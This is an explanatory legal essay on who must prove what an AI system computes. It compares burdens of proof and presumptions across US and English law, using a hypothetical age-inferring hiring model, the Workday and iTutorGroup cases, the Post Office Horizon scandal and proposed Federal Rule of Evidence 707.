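# Who must prove what an AI system computes: burdens and standards of proof between developers and challengers

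## What a burden of proof is, and what there is to prove about an AI system

A burden of proof is a rule about who must establish a disputed fact and who loses if nobody does. Courts need such rules because they have to decide cases even when they cannot find out what happened. Disputes over artificial intelligence often depend on a system's internal function, meaning what it computes between taking in an input and giving an output, and this is awkward to prove. The parties are the developer, who built or controls the system, and a challenger, who disputes the developer's account and may be a job applicant, a criminal defendant, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

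Suppose a vendor sells employers a hiring model that scores applications, and employers interview the highest-scoring applicants. The vendor says the model ignores age. A rejected applicant, aged 58, says it infers age from the graduation year on the application. Both could be sincere, because the vendor may only mean that the model receives no field marked "age". A model without that field can still treat a 1990 degree as a sign that the applicant is in their late fifties. Lawyers call the graduation year in this example a proxy for age. Proxies already figure in litigation. The American Society of Employers' *Update on the Mobley AI Applicant Class Action Case Against Workday* reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California over hiring software, the judge allowed a disability claim based partly on gaps in employment to proceed.

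### Four claims about one model

The applicant's complaint could mean at least four things. It could be about a pattern in the outputs, where older applicants rank lower, or about dependence, where changing only the graduation year changes the rank. It could also be about mechanism, where some variable inside the model tracks age and feeds into the score, or about purpose, where someone designed or trained the model to do this.

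To prove a pattern, the applicant needs a statistician and the ages and ranks of many people who applied for comparable jobs, but nobody has to examine the model's internals. A pattern can arise even if the model doesn't use graduation year. Suppose the model shortlists half of the applicants who list a recent software certificate and nobody else. If 40 per cent of younger applicants and 20 per cent of older ones list one, the model shortlists 20 per cent of the younger group and 10 per cent of the older group, and it would do the same if graduation years were removed from the applications. Conversely, a model that ranks applicants lower for early graduation years but higher for long experience might show no overall gap between the age groups.

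*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that most discrimination plaintiffs in the United States must offer some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to explain anything. In employment, housing and jury selection, though, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to require an explanation. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a University of Miami law review piece, the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

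*Mobley* is a case of this type. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the law firm Duane Morris, lists the surviving federal claims as disparate impact by race, disability and age. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a group action because the plaintiffs had alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). More than 15,000 people joined. The parties also dispute a more basic fact, whether the software scored the applicants at all. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday adds that the three features in dispute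 came from two companies, learned from different data and run only as each customer configures them. If so, "the model" is several models, and a pattern in the results of one is weak evidence about the others.

Showing dependence requires an experiment rather than a survey. The applicant submits the same application twice, changing only the graduation year. This requires black-box access, the ability to query a system without seeing inside it. A woman over 55 ran roughly this test on the tutoring company iTutorGroup. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the company's software rejected her automatically when she gave her true birth date, and she got an interview when she gave a later one. HR Dive reported that the rest of the second application was identical and that she sent it about a day after the first.

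One pair of applications is weak evidence, because settings or staff can change overnight, but many pairs with the same result would be hard to dismiss. Graduation year is harder to vary than birth date. If a tester changes it from 1990 to 2012 but leaves in a first graduate job from 1991, the application contradicts itself, and the contradiction may change the score. A test that finds no change does not show that the model ignores age, because it could be inferring age from the dates of early jobs.

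Even a clean result doesn't show why the year matters. The model might use it to estimate age, judge how recent someone's training is, or measure the gap between a degree and a first job. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that this problem recurs in litigation, where many explanations fit the same observed outputs but only some of them are relevant to liability.

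To establish mechanism, an expert normally needs white-box access, which is the ability to inspect the model's code, its internal activity and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The expert has to show that age can be read off some internal variable and that altering the variable alters the score. Researchers can often show the first without the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how work on "probes", small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal activity, produced a rich catalogue of what that activity contains. It warns that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. For example, a hiring model might carry a good estimate of age as a by-product of reading whole career histories but never use it in the score.

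An age variable that feeds the score also doesn't show that anyone wanted it there. If the employers in the training data mostly hired younger people, training could have produced the variable without the vendor requesting it or knowing about it. Proving purpose requires evidence about people, such as instructions to engineers, internal messages, the choice of training target, and what managers did after seeing test results. The EEOC (2025), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. An explicit cut-off like that would come close to proving purpose, because someone must have written it into the software. iTutorGroup denied the allegation and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on it.

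Purpose does not prove the other claims. An engineer may have meant the model to favour the young and failed.

### Producing evidence and persuading

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in the case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In American civil cases, the party seeking relief bears the burden of persuasion by default. Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, called decisions that place the entire burden on the other side from the outset "extremely rare".

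In the hiring case, the applicant normally starts with both burdens. An applicant who has only a rejection email and a suspicion has not met the burden of production, and a judge can end the case without a trial. Several hundred paired applications in which the one with the earlier graduation year consistently scores lower would probably meet it, and the vendor would then have a strong practical reason to respond. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group describe many civil cases this way: the plaintiff presents evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant must offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. But the applicant still has the burden of persuasion. Even if the vendor calls no witnesses, the jury may find the tests unconvincing, in which case the applicant loses.

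### How convinced the court must be

The standard of proof sets how convinced the decision-maker must be. Most civil claims require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Some civil matters, including fraud claims in many US states, require clear and convincing evidence, a distinctly higher standard. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts are mostly unwilling to put numbers on the two higher standards.

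Suppose a jury thinks it 70 per cent likely that the hiring model depends on graduation year. The applicant would win that point in an ordinary civil claim but would probably lose it under the clear and convincing standard. A prosecutor who charged the vendor with fraud for saying that the model ignores age would certainly fail on that evidence, before the jury considered what the vendor knew.

The standard of proof applies to whichever claim the law makes relevant, and the same evidence supports the four claims to different degrees. Suppose the jury thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model depends on graduation year and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it does so by estimating age. The chance that the model uses graduation year to estimate age is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. The applicant has comfortably proved dependence but narrowly failed to prove mechanism, even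 though each step was more likely than not.

### Presumptions

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw from certain basic facts unless the other side answers it. For example, a rule could require the court to presume that a model uses age if an applicant shows that changing only the graduation year changes the applicant's rank. How much this helps the applicant depends on what the vendor must do to answer the presumption, and American jurisdictions differ on that.

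Under the federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption has to produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. The vendor could meet this duty by calling an engineer to testify that the model uses graduation year to judge how recent a person's training is. The applicant would then have to persuade the jury without the presumption's help. North Dakota's rule is stronger. The party facing the presumption must prove that the presumed fact does not exist, according to the explanatory note published by the North Dakota Courts, so the vendor would have to convince the jury that the model does not use age. If the jury could not decide between the engineer and the applicant's expert, the vendor would win under the federal rule and the applicant would win under North Dakota's.

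According to the same note, a "conclusive" presumption, one that no evidence can overcome, is not a presumption. A legislature that made a failed paired test conclusive would be banning models that fail it.

### Admissibility

A judge must admit this material before a jury can weigh it. Under Rule 104 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the judge decides preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified and whether a privilege protects a document. For expert evidence, the judge also decides whether the method is reliable, and the party offering the evidence must show that the method is more likely than not reliable.

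The standard for admitting evidence is worded like the ordinary civil standard, but it applies to a different question. A judge who admits the applicant's paired tests has found that paired testing, done as the expert did it, is a reliable way to detect dependence. The jury must still decide whether this model depends on graduation year. Excluding the tests, however, can end the case, because an applicant with no other evidence cannot meet the burden of production.

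Rule-makers are still working out how to treat machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to vouch for it, such as an automated audit that the vendor offers to show there is no age effect. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), considered reliability, rather than authenticity, the central problem with machine learning. Its draft rule would require the party offering such evidence to prove its reliability by a preponderance, for example through validation studies showing a low error rate. In May 2026 the committee revised the proposed rule, numbered 707, and recommended no action on it for now (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

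### When the burden decides the case

The burden of persuasion changes the result only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Whoever bears the burden, the applicant wins if the vendor's own emails describe an age filter, and the vendor wins if thousands of well-designed tests show no direct or indirect effect of age.

*Schaffer* is a rare case that shows the effect of the burden of proof, because the same judge decided the same evidence twice. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities objected to the schooling that a Maryland district had offered and sought to recover private school fees. The administrative law judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district had the burden. The administrative law judge reconsidered, found the evidence truly in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court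 later put the burden back on the parents, and they lost.

The Court also remarked that very few cases will be so evenly balanced. That is a fair point about school hearings, where parents can see all of the child's records and get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagree with the school's. The Court relied on those rights when it rejected the parents' best argument, that a litigant should not have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of an opponent. A job applicant has no comparable right to examine a hiring model. Disputes about internal function are probably left unresolved more often than school disputes, because the evidence that would settle them never reaches the court. The party with the burden then loses, just as it would if the evidence were evenly balanced. But Cen and her co-authors found that cases over AI systems often stall or settle before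 trial, when the challenger cannot make the early showing needed to obtain evidence.

### Why the evidence is hard to read, and who has it

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, so a competent reader could find the line of code that sets an age cut-off. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with machine learning, in which developers gather data that represent the problem and a training procedure fits a mathematical model to those data, often with a great many parameters. As a result, Barez and co-authors write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

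Not every learned model is opaque. Suppose training produced this formula:

score = 0.5 × skills match + 0.02 × (graduation year − 1980)

Anyone with the formula can see that a 1990 graduate scores half a point below a 2015 graduate with the same skills. A large neural network has no single term for graduation year. It passes the application through many layers of arithmetic, so the effect of the year depends on everything else in the application, and information about age may be spread across many internal quantities that also serve other purposes. Even with the weights, the vendor's own engineers may not know whether the model estimates age. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and they can answer some questions of this kind, but far from all.

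A description of the training method does not show what a model computes either. Two vendors could use the same published method on different hiring records and find that only one of the resulting models depends on graduation year.

The developer usually holds the weights, training data, and logs of inputs and outputs that an expert would need, while the applicant sees only a rejection. Cen, Ismael and Zheng identify seven kinds of unequal access in these disputes, including access to expertise and computing power. Sometimes the material is scattered among several parties, which can be worse for the challenger. In *Mobley*, the applicants asked Workday for its bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the magistrate judge refused both requests on May 29, 2026. Attorney-client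 privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. The judge found that Workday did not control the applicant data because it had no legal right to demand it from customers, although some of the third parties the applicants had subpoenaed were telling them to get it from Workday. The applicants did win access to Workday's filings on the demographics of its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools and the filings bear on what it knew about disparities. In an earlier dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), accepted Workday's statement that no data existed on the group membership of people in its bias evaluation.

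In those requests, the applicants sought evidence of a pattern, not information about the inside of a model. A pattern needs the least access to prove of the four claims, but they still could not get most of the evidence from Workday.

### Five views

Justice Stevens, concurring in *Schaffer*, treated it as agreed that no single principle determines who bears the burden of proof when a statute is silent. There are five main views on who should bear it for AI systems.

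- The challenger must prove the fault, as plaintiffs ordinarily do, so the applicant has to show that the hiring model uses age.
- Whoever relies on a system must show that it works, so an employer or vendor that defends a rejection by pointing to the model's score has to justify the score.
- The burden should move to the developer when a system is too opaque to challenge, so the applicant would need to show only some basic facts before the vendor had to disprove the rest.
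- Developers must prove their claims before release, so the vendor would have to satisfy a regulator that the model ignores age before any employer used it.
- Challengers need access rather than a different burden, so the applicant would still have to prove the case but could test the model and examine the records first.

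## The view that the challenger must prove the fault

Under the ordinary rule, whoever asserts a fact has to prove it, as the rejected applicant must in the hiring case. The argument for applying this rule to software is fairly good.

Most systems in daily use work most of the time. If a court knows only that a bank relies on its ledger every day, it will be right far more often if it assumes the ledger was working than if it assumes the ledger was broken.

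The vendor would also have the harder fact to prove. The applicant can show that the model uses age by finding one route by which age gets in, such as graduation year, but to show that it doesn't, the vendor has to rule out every route, including ones nobody has thought of. Programmers have the same trouble with bugs, because one failed test proves a fault, but a thousand passed tests don't rule out a fault on an input nobody tried.

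Weak claims are another concern. If an allegation were enough to make the vendor justify its model, any of thousands of rejected applicants could impose that expense just by sending a letter, and the vendor might pay to settle meritless claims.

Finally, courts use much computer evidence that nobody seriously doubts. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a transcript of a House of Lords debate, the justice minister Baroness Levitt lists text messages, emails, vehicle-licensing printouts, GP records and criminal records from the police national computer as evidence that reaches criminal courts every day. Calling an engineer to vouch for such evidence in every trial would take a lot of time and change very few verdicts.

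### From section 69 to the presumption

English criminal law applies a strong form of this reasoning to computers. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law, paraphrases the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

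Until 2000 the rule was close to the opposite. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. A prosecutor could therefore admit that the software had bugs, as long as they had not affected the document.

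In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main causes of inaccuracy, because most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data entry. It also thought certifying complex machines was becoming impractical, especially for a party who had only received a printout from someone else's computer. Without section 69, courts would fall back on an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments are in working order. According to Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, the Commission believed that this "would work fairly". It assumed that a defendant would need very little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the machine. Parliament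 repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption replaced it the following year.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Commission based its recommendation on simple breath-alcohol testers, even though computer systems had plainly become much more complex by then. Mason is a barrister who co-edits a practitioners' text on electronic evidence. The criticism seems right. A breath tester measures one thing, and a technician can check it against a sample of known strength. Nobody can check a national accounting network that way, because its errors may depend on a rare combination of events at one branch on one day.

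### How a defendant is meant to displace it

On paper, the procedure is undemanding.

1. The prosecution puts in a computer record, for example a printout showing that a branch is £20,000 short. It calls no evidence about the software, because the presumption stands in for that evidence.
2. The defendant offers some evidence that the system may not have been working correctly. In Mason's view, it should be enough to cast some doubt on the record's reliability, or on whether the system belongs to a class of reliable devices at all.
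3. The prosecution must then prove that the system was working. A justice minister, Alex Chalk, confirmed this in 2020 in a written answer, Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2020): once there is contrary evidence, the party producing the record has to satisfy the court.
4. If the prosecution fails, it has to prove the shortfall some other way. If it succeeds, the jury still decides whether all the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

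So the English presumption should shift only the burden of production, as the American federal rule does. Mason insists on this reading because the alternative would put the burden of persuasion on criminal defendants.

The first piece of contrary evidence is hard to get because it would normally come from error logs, source code, lists of known bugs or complaints from other users, all of which the system's owner holds. A defendant who asks for these records may be told that there is no reason to doubt the system, but can't give a reason without them. Mason reports that judges frequently confuse the presumption with the separate question of disclosure, and refuse requests for technical records on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. Defendants also struggle to pay for experts, and their lawyers often don't know what to ask for. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, offers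 a sensible general test, which is that a presumption begins to cause miscarriages of justice when what it presumes is unrealistic or when it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it.

It is also odd to defend this presumption by the ordinary rule that whoever asserts must prove, because in a theft trial that rule counts against it. In the hiring case, the applicant brings the claim and alleges the fault, so the rule places the burden on the applicant. In a theft trial, the prosecution asserts that money is missing and offers the computer record as proof, so a defendant who says the record is wrong is denying the charge. The ordinary rule would therefore require the prosecution to prove that the record is accurate. The presumption is an exception to that rule that turns the defendant into the challenger, though its supporters can still rely on the argument from routine evidence.

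### Horizon

The Post Office cases are the main test of how the presumption works in practice. The Horizon computer system, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Post Office branches, many of which sub-postmasters ran as independent operators. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss. From 1999 it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters and employees for theft and fraud on such evidence, according to *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable*, a paper that criticises the presumption. Courts imprisoned some, fined others and confiscated property. In its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice accepts that "hundreds" of the convictions were wrongful but gives no exact number.

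Many of the shortfalls came from the software. Mason, adopting the law professor Daniel Seng's analysis, traces the problem to defects that arose when branch terminals sent transaction data to the central system. The Post Office based its prosecutions on the central records, so a sub-postmaster could enter every sale correctly and still appear to owe thousands of pounds.

Sub-postmasters had almost no way to show that the system was at fault. Lawal and co-authors list the obstacles as lack of access to source code and logs, lack of technical expertise and the prohibitive cost of experts. Each defendant also had first-hand knowledge of only one branch, where a false shortfall looks much like a theft. Individual challenges failed. Only a group action, with extensive expert evidence on both sides, established what the system had been doing.

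That action led to the Horizon Issues judgment, *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, in December 2019. Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause, and had caused, discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, alter or delete branch transaction data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The finding on remote access weakened the prosecutions independently of the bugs, because a shortfall proved little against a sub-postmaster if somebody else could have changed the accounts.

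Horizon also exposes a mistake in the argument that most systems work most of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, making 120,000 sets a year, and the software gets 99.99 per cent of them right. If every error is a false shortfall, there are 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff also cause 24 real ones, a third of all shortfalls are false, and the odds in favour of theft are only two to one, far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The system's overall reliability is the wrong figure to start from because prosecutors select the cases with shortfalls, so a court never sees the other 119,964 sets of accounts.

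### How much the presumption was to blame

People who know the Post Office cases well disagree about the role the presumption played in them. Lawal's group write that it was "precisely the presumption of reliability" that allowed the miscarriages of justice. But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published on Post Office Scandal, a website that follows the affair, reports that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. Mason concedes that, outside road traffic law, parties explicitly relied on it in few or no reported cases, but he argues that the prosecuting barrister did use it at the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress.

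The lack of citations is weak evidence, because lawyers rarely cite a rule that nobody is contesting. The government made a better argument when it announced its review. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and notes that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. According to Lawal and colleagues, the Post Office and Fujitsu both assured courts that Horizon was robust. They would probably have given the same assurance under section 69.

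The Post Office's earlier system, Capture, gives some support to that guess. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords in March 2026 that Capture's program "was wrong" and had relied on corrupted floppy disks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The first Capture conviction was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. Capture came before Horizon, so section 69 was presumably in force for most or all of the Capture prosecutions, and if the convictions turn out to be unsafe, the old rule did not prevent them.

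Section 69 would have required the Post Office to produce somebody to vouch for Horizon, and the defence could have asked that person about known faults without first having to find a fault itself. Most likely, the failures of disclosure did most of the harm and the presumption made them harder to expose.

### What might replace it

The call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, "including Artificial Intelligence and algorithms". Its examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, automated fraud or plagiarism detectors, and automated reports built from entries on handheld devices. The reform would exclude material that, in the ministry's view, a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones.

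Mason thinks that this line doesn't hold, because the software that extracts data from a phone can itself make mistakes. He proposes that the parties first agree on which computer evidence is undisputed, such as emails they exchanged. For the rest, the court would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation, under a code of practice or rule of court, and the party introducing the evidence would have to prove it authentic. This answers most of the argument from routine evidence, since nobody would have to prove an undisputed printout, but it depends on defendants knowing which records to dispute. Professor Peter Sommer, whose submission Mason draws on, emphasised training for lawyers and judges, and thought that the ministry was picturing a single large system when modern evidence comes from many kinds of software.

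The PROBabLE Futures group, to which Lawal and colleagues belong, would instead match the scrutiny to the technology, using three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Manufacturers and users would have to hand over error reports, maintenance records, transaction logs and information about remote access. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the evidence was reliable and properly generated. That requirement is severe for a record that plays a minor part in a case, but it adds little to what the criminal standard should already require when the record is the only evidence that a crime took place, as a Horizon shortfall often was.

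The best remaining defence of the presumption is that it suits routine devices, and the tiers allow for this. The ministry takes a similar view in leaving breathalysers out of its reform. If a device does one job, is regulated externally and is regularly calibrated, a court that presumes it was working is relying on checks that have already happened. Mason accepts that the presumption properly covers classes of instrument that courts have recognised as generally trustworthy, but he doubts whether even these deserve it now that software controls most of them.

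Machine learning belongs at the other end of the scale, partly because showing that a system operated correctly may not settle the dispute. A face-recognition program that returns the closest match in its database is working as its designers intended, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. The hiring model can run without a software fault and still infer age from graduation year. In both cases, a court could rightly presume correct operation and still not know whether the match is the right person or whether the model ignores age. Lawal and colleagues knew of no British case in which anyone had challenged the evidential reliability of the probabilistic systems that police use, so it is unclear how far courts would extend the presumption to them.

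### What the government decided

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. Baroness Levitt, replying for the government, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she thought the amendment was too broad and feared it could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill" by covering every text message and medical record. She saw "a very different case" for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

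Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower version. According to Parallel Parliament, it would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: where nobody challenged it, where the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or where the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answered the standstill objection quite well, because most routine records would have been admitted unchallenged. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat front benches supported it. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter in which Levitt described stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison gives the proposal some support, though a summary of formal rules doesn't show how strictly courts apply them.

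The government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but pointed out that this route left the presumption in place and asked what would happen in civil cases. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it. The bill became law on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament.

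The rules could probably solve only part of the problem. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Better compliance would help some defendants, but it would not create a new condition for computer evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record that, in a discussion of expert witnesses, the committee agreed its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the committee can require prosecutors to say more about their systems but cannot abolish a common-law presumption. By late 2026 the government appears to have chosen procedural reform and left the presumption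 alone. A defendant in England who disputes a computer record still has to find the first evidence of a fault.

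## The view that whoever relies on a system must show it works

American law on expert evidence takes the opposite approach to the English presumption that computers work. The party offering a technical conclusion has to show that its method is reliable, even if the opponent hasn't found a fault. If the vendor in the hiring case offered an automated audit, it would have to show, before the jury heard the result, that the audit can detect age effects. The applicant's expert would likewise have to show that a technique for finding age inside a neural network works.

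The main argument for this duty is that the party relying on a tool chose it and could have chosen one that outsiders can test. Jurors also have little basis for discounting a risk score or a DNA statistic, so they may defer to it. But the duty keeps out some good evidence because nobody has yet shown that it is reliable, and this may hurt the weaker party. In the case that started this body of law, for example, the defendant was trying to prove his innocence.

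### From general acceptance to Rule 702

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that a blood-pressure test showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the testimony because the test was not generally accepted among physiologists and psychologists. Several states still use versions of this standard. It sensibly lets judges rely on scientists' opinion of a method, but it works badly for proprietary programs because scientists can accept the statistical method a program is meant to follow without ever having examined the program itself.

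Federal courts stopped using *Frye* after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess reliability for themselves, and suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use
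- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a method can pass without satisfying every factor. The applicant's paired tests would probably do well, because an expert could report how often they give the wrong answer. To find out, the expert could build one model that uses graduation year and another that ignores it, then run the paired applications through both.

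Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions for expert testimony: (a) the expert's specialised knowledge must help the judge or jury, (b) the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, (c) it must come from reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case. Since December 2023 the rule's text has also required the party offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets these conditions.

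The Supreme Court had adopted that standard for preliminary questions in 1987. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that rule-makers wrote it into Rule 702 because many courts were leaving the conditions to the jury as questions about the weight of the evidence. The change matters a good deal for condition (d). A DNA program may work well on samples from two people and poorly on samples from five. If the sample in the case has five contributors, the prosecution must satisfy the judge that the program can handle it. The judge can't admit the result and leave the defence to raise the problem in cross-examination.

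### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it covers an AI tool that an expert relies on. It doesn't clearly cover output that a party offers on its own, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program, as the committee puts it. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. A party can already use a certificate to show that a printout came from a particular program, but the certificate doesn't show that the output is correct.

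Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standard for human expert testimony to machine output. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, reproduces the version released for public comment in August 2025. That version covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met the conditions in Rule 702(a) to (d). The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

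The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to changes and 27 opposed it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers and business groups objected for nearly opposite reasons. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that "machine-generated" would cover GPS metadata, surveillance footage and electronic health records. Claimants use such records constantly and would have had to pay to prove them reliable. Business groups were more worried that the rule would let in too much. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm that promotes free enterprise, applauds the rule's goals but predicts that its text would encourage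 parties to offer unreliable evidence. Before the October conference, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

The Justice Department would prefer no rule. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it said the proposal was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders already see this kind of evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but thought an AI tool's inferences about patterns or relationships in those contents need more scrutiny. Law360 also reports litigators' warnings that judges accept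 AI evidence at face value. Judges who do so have no reason to write an opinion about it, so it is hard to tell from court records how common the problem is.

On May 7, 2026, the committee settled on a revised draft that addresses several of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated, drops the exemption for instruments and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee had also considered requiring an expert in every case, either for admissibility alone or at trial too.

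The draft's explanatory note lists factors for a judge to consider. For the vendor's audit, the judge would ask whether the vendor had validated it on applicants like those in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether the applicant's expert could get a licence to run it. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result hasn't shown that it's reliable. That party might still show reliability through an expert who explains how the developer trained the system and presents validation studies with a low error rate.

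The committee agreed unanimously to take this draft to a conference in the autumn instead of publishing it for comment again. Its report for the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which reviews proposed rules, listed Rule 707 for information only, so the Standing Committee had no proposal to approve. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the conference took place in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Its effect on Rule 707 is unclear. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. According to the Texas essay, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

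The committee's draft rule on deepfakes, 901(c), would put the initial burden on the challenger, who would have to present evidence that a recording was fabricated before the other side had to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could present such evidence if good deepfakes are undetectable. The sub-postmasters who disputed Horizon's accounts had much the same difficulty. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, suggested that challengers could use circumstantial signs, such as the device a file came from.

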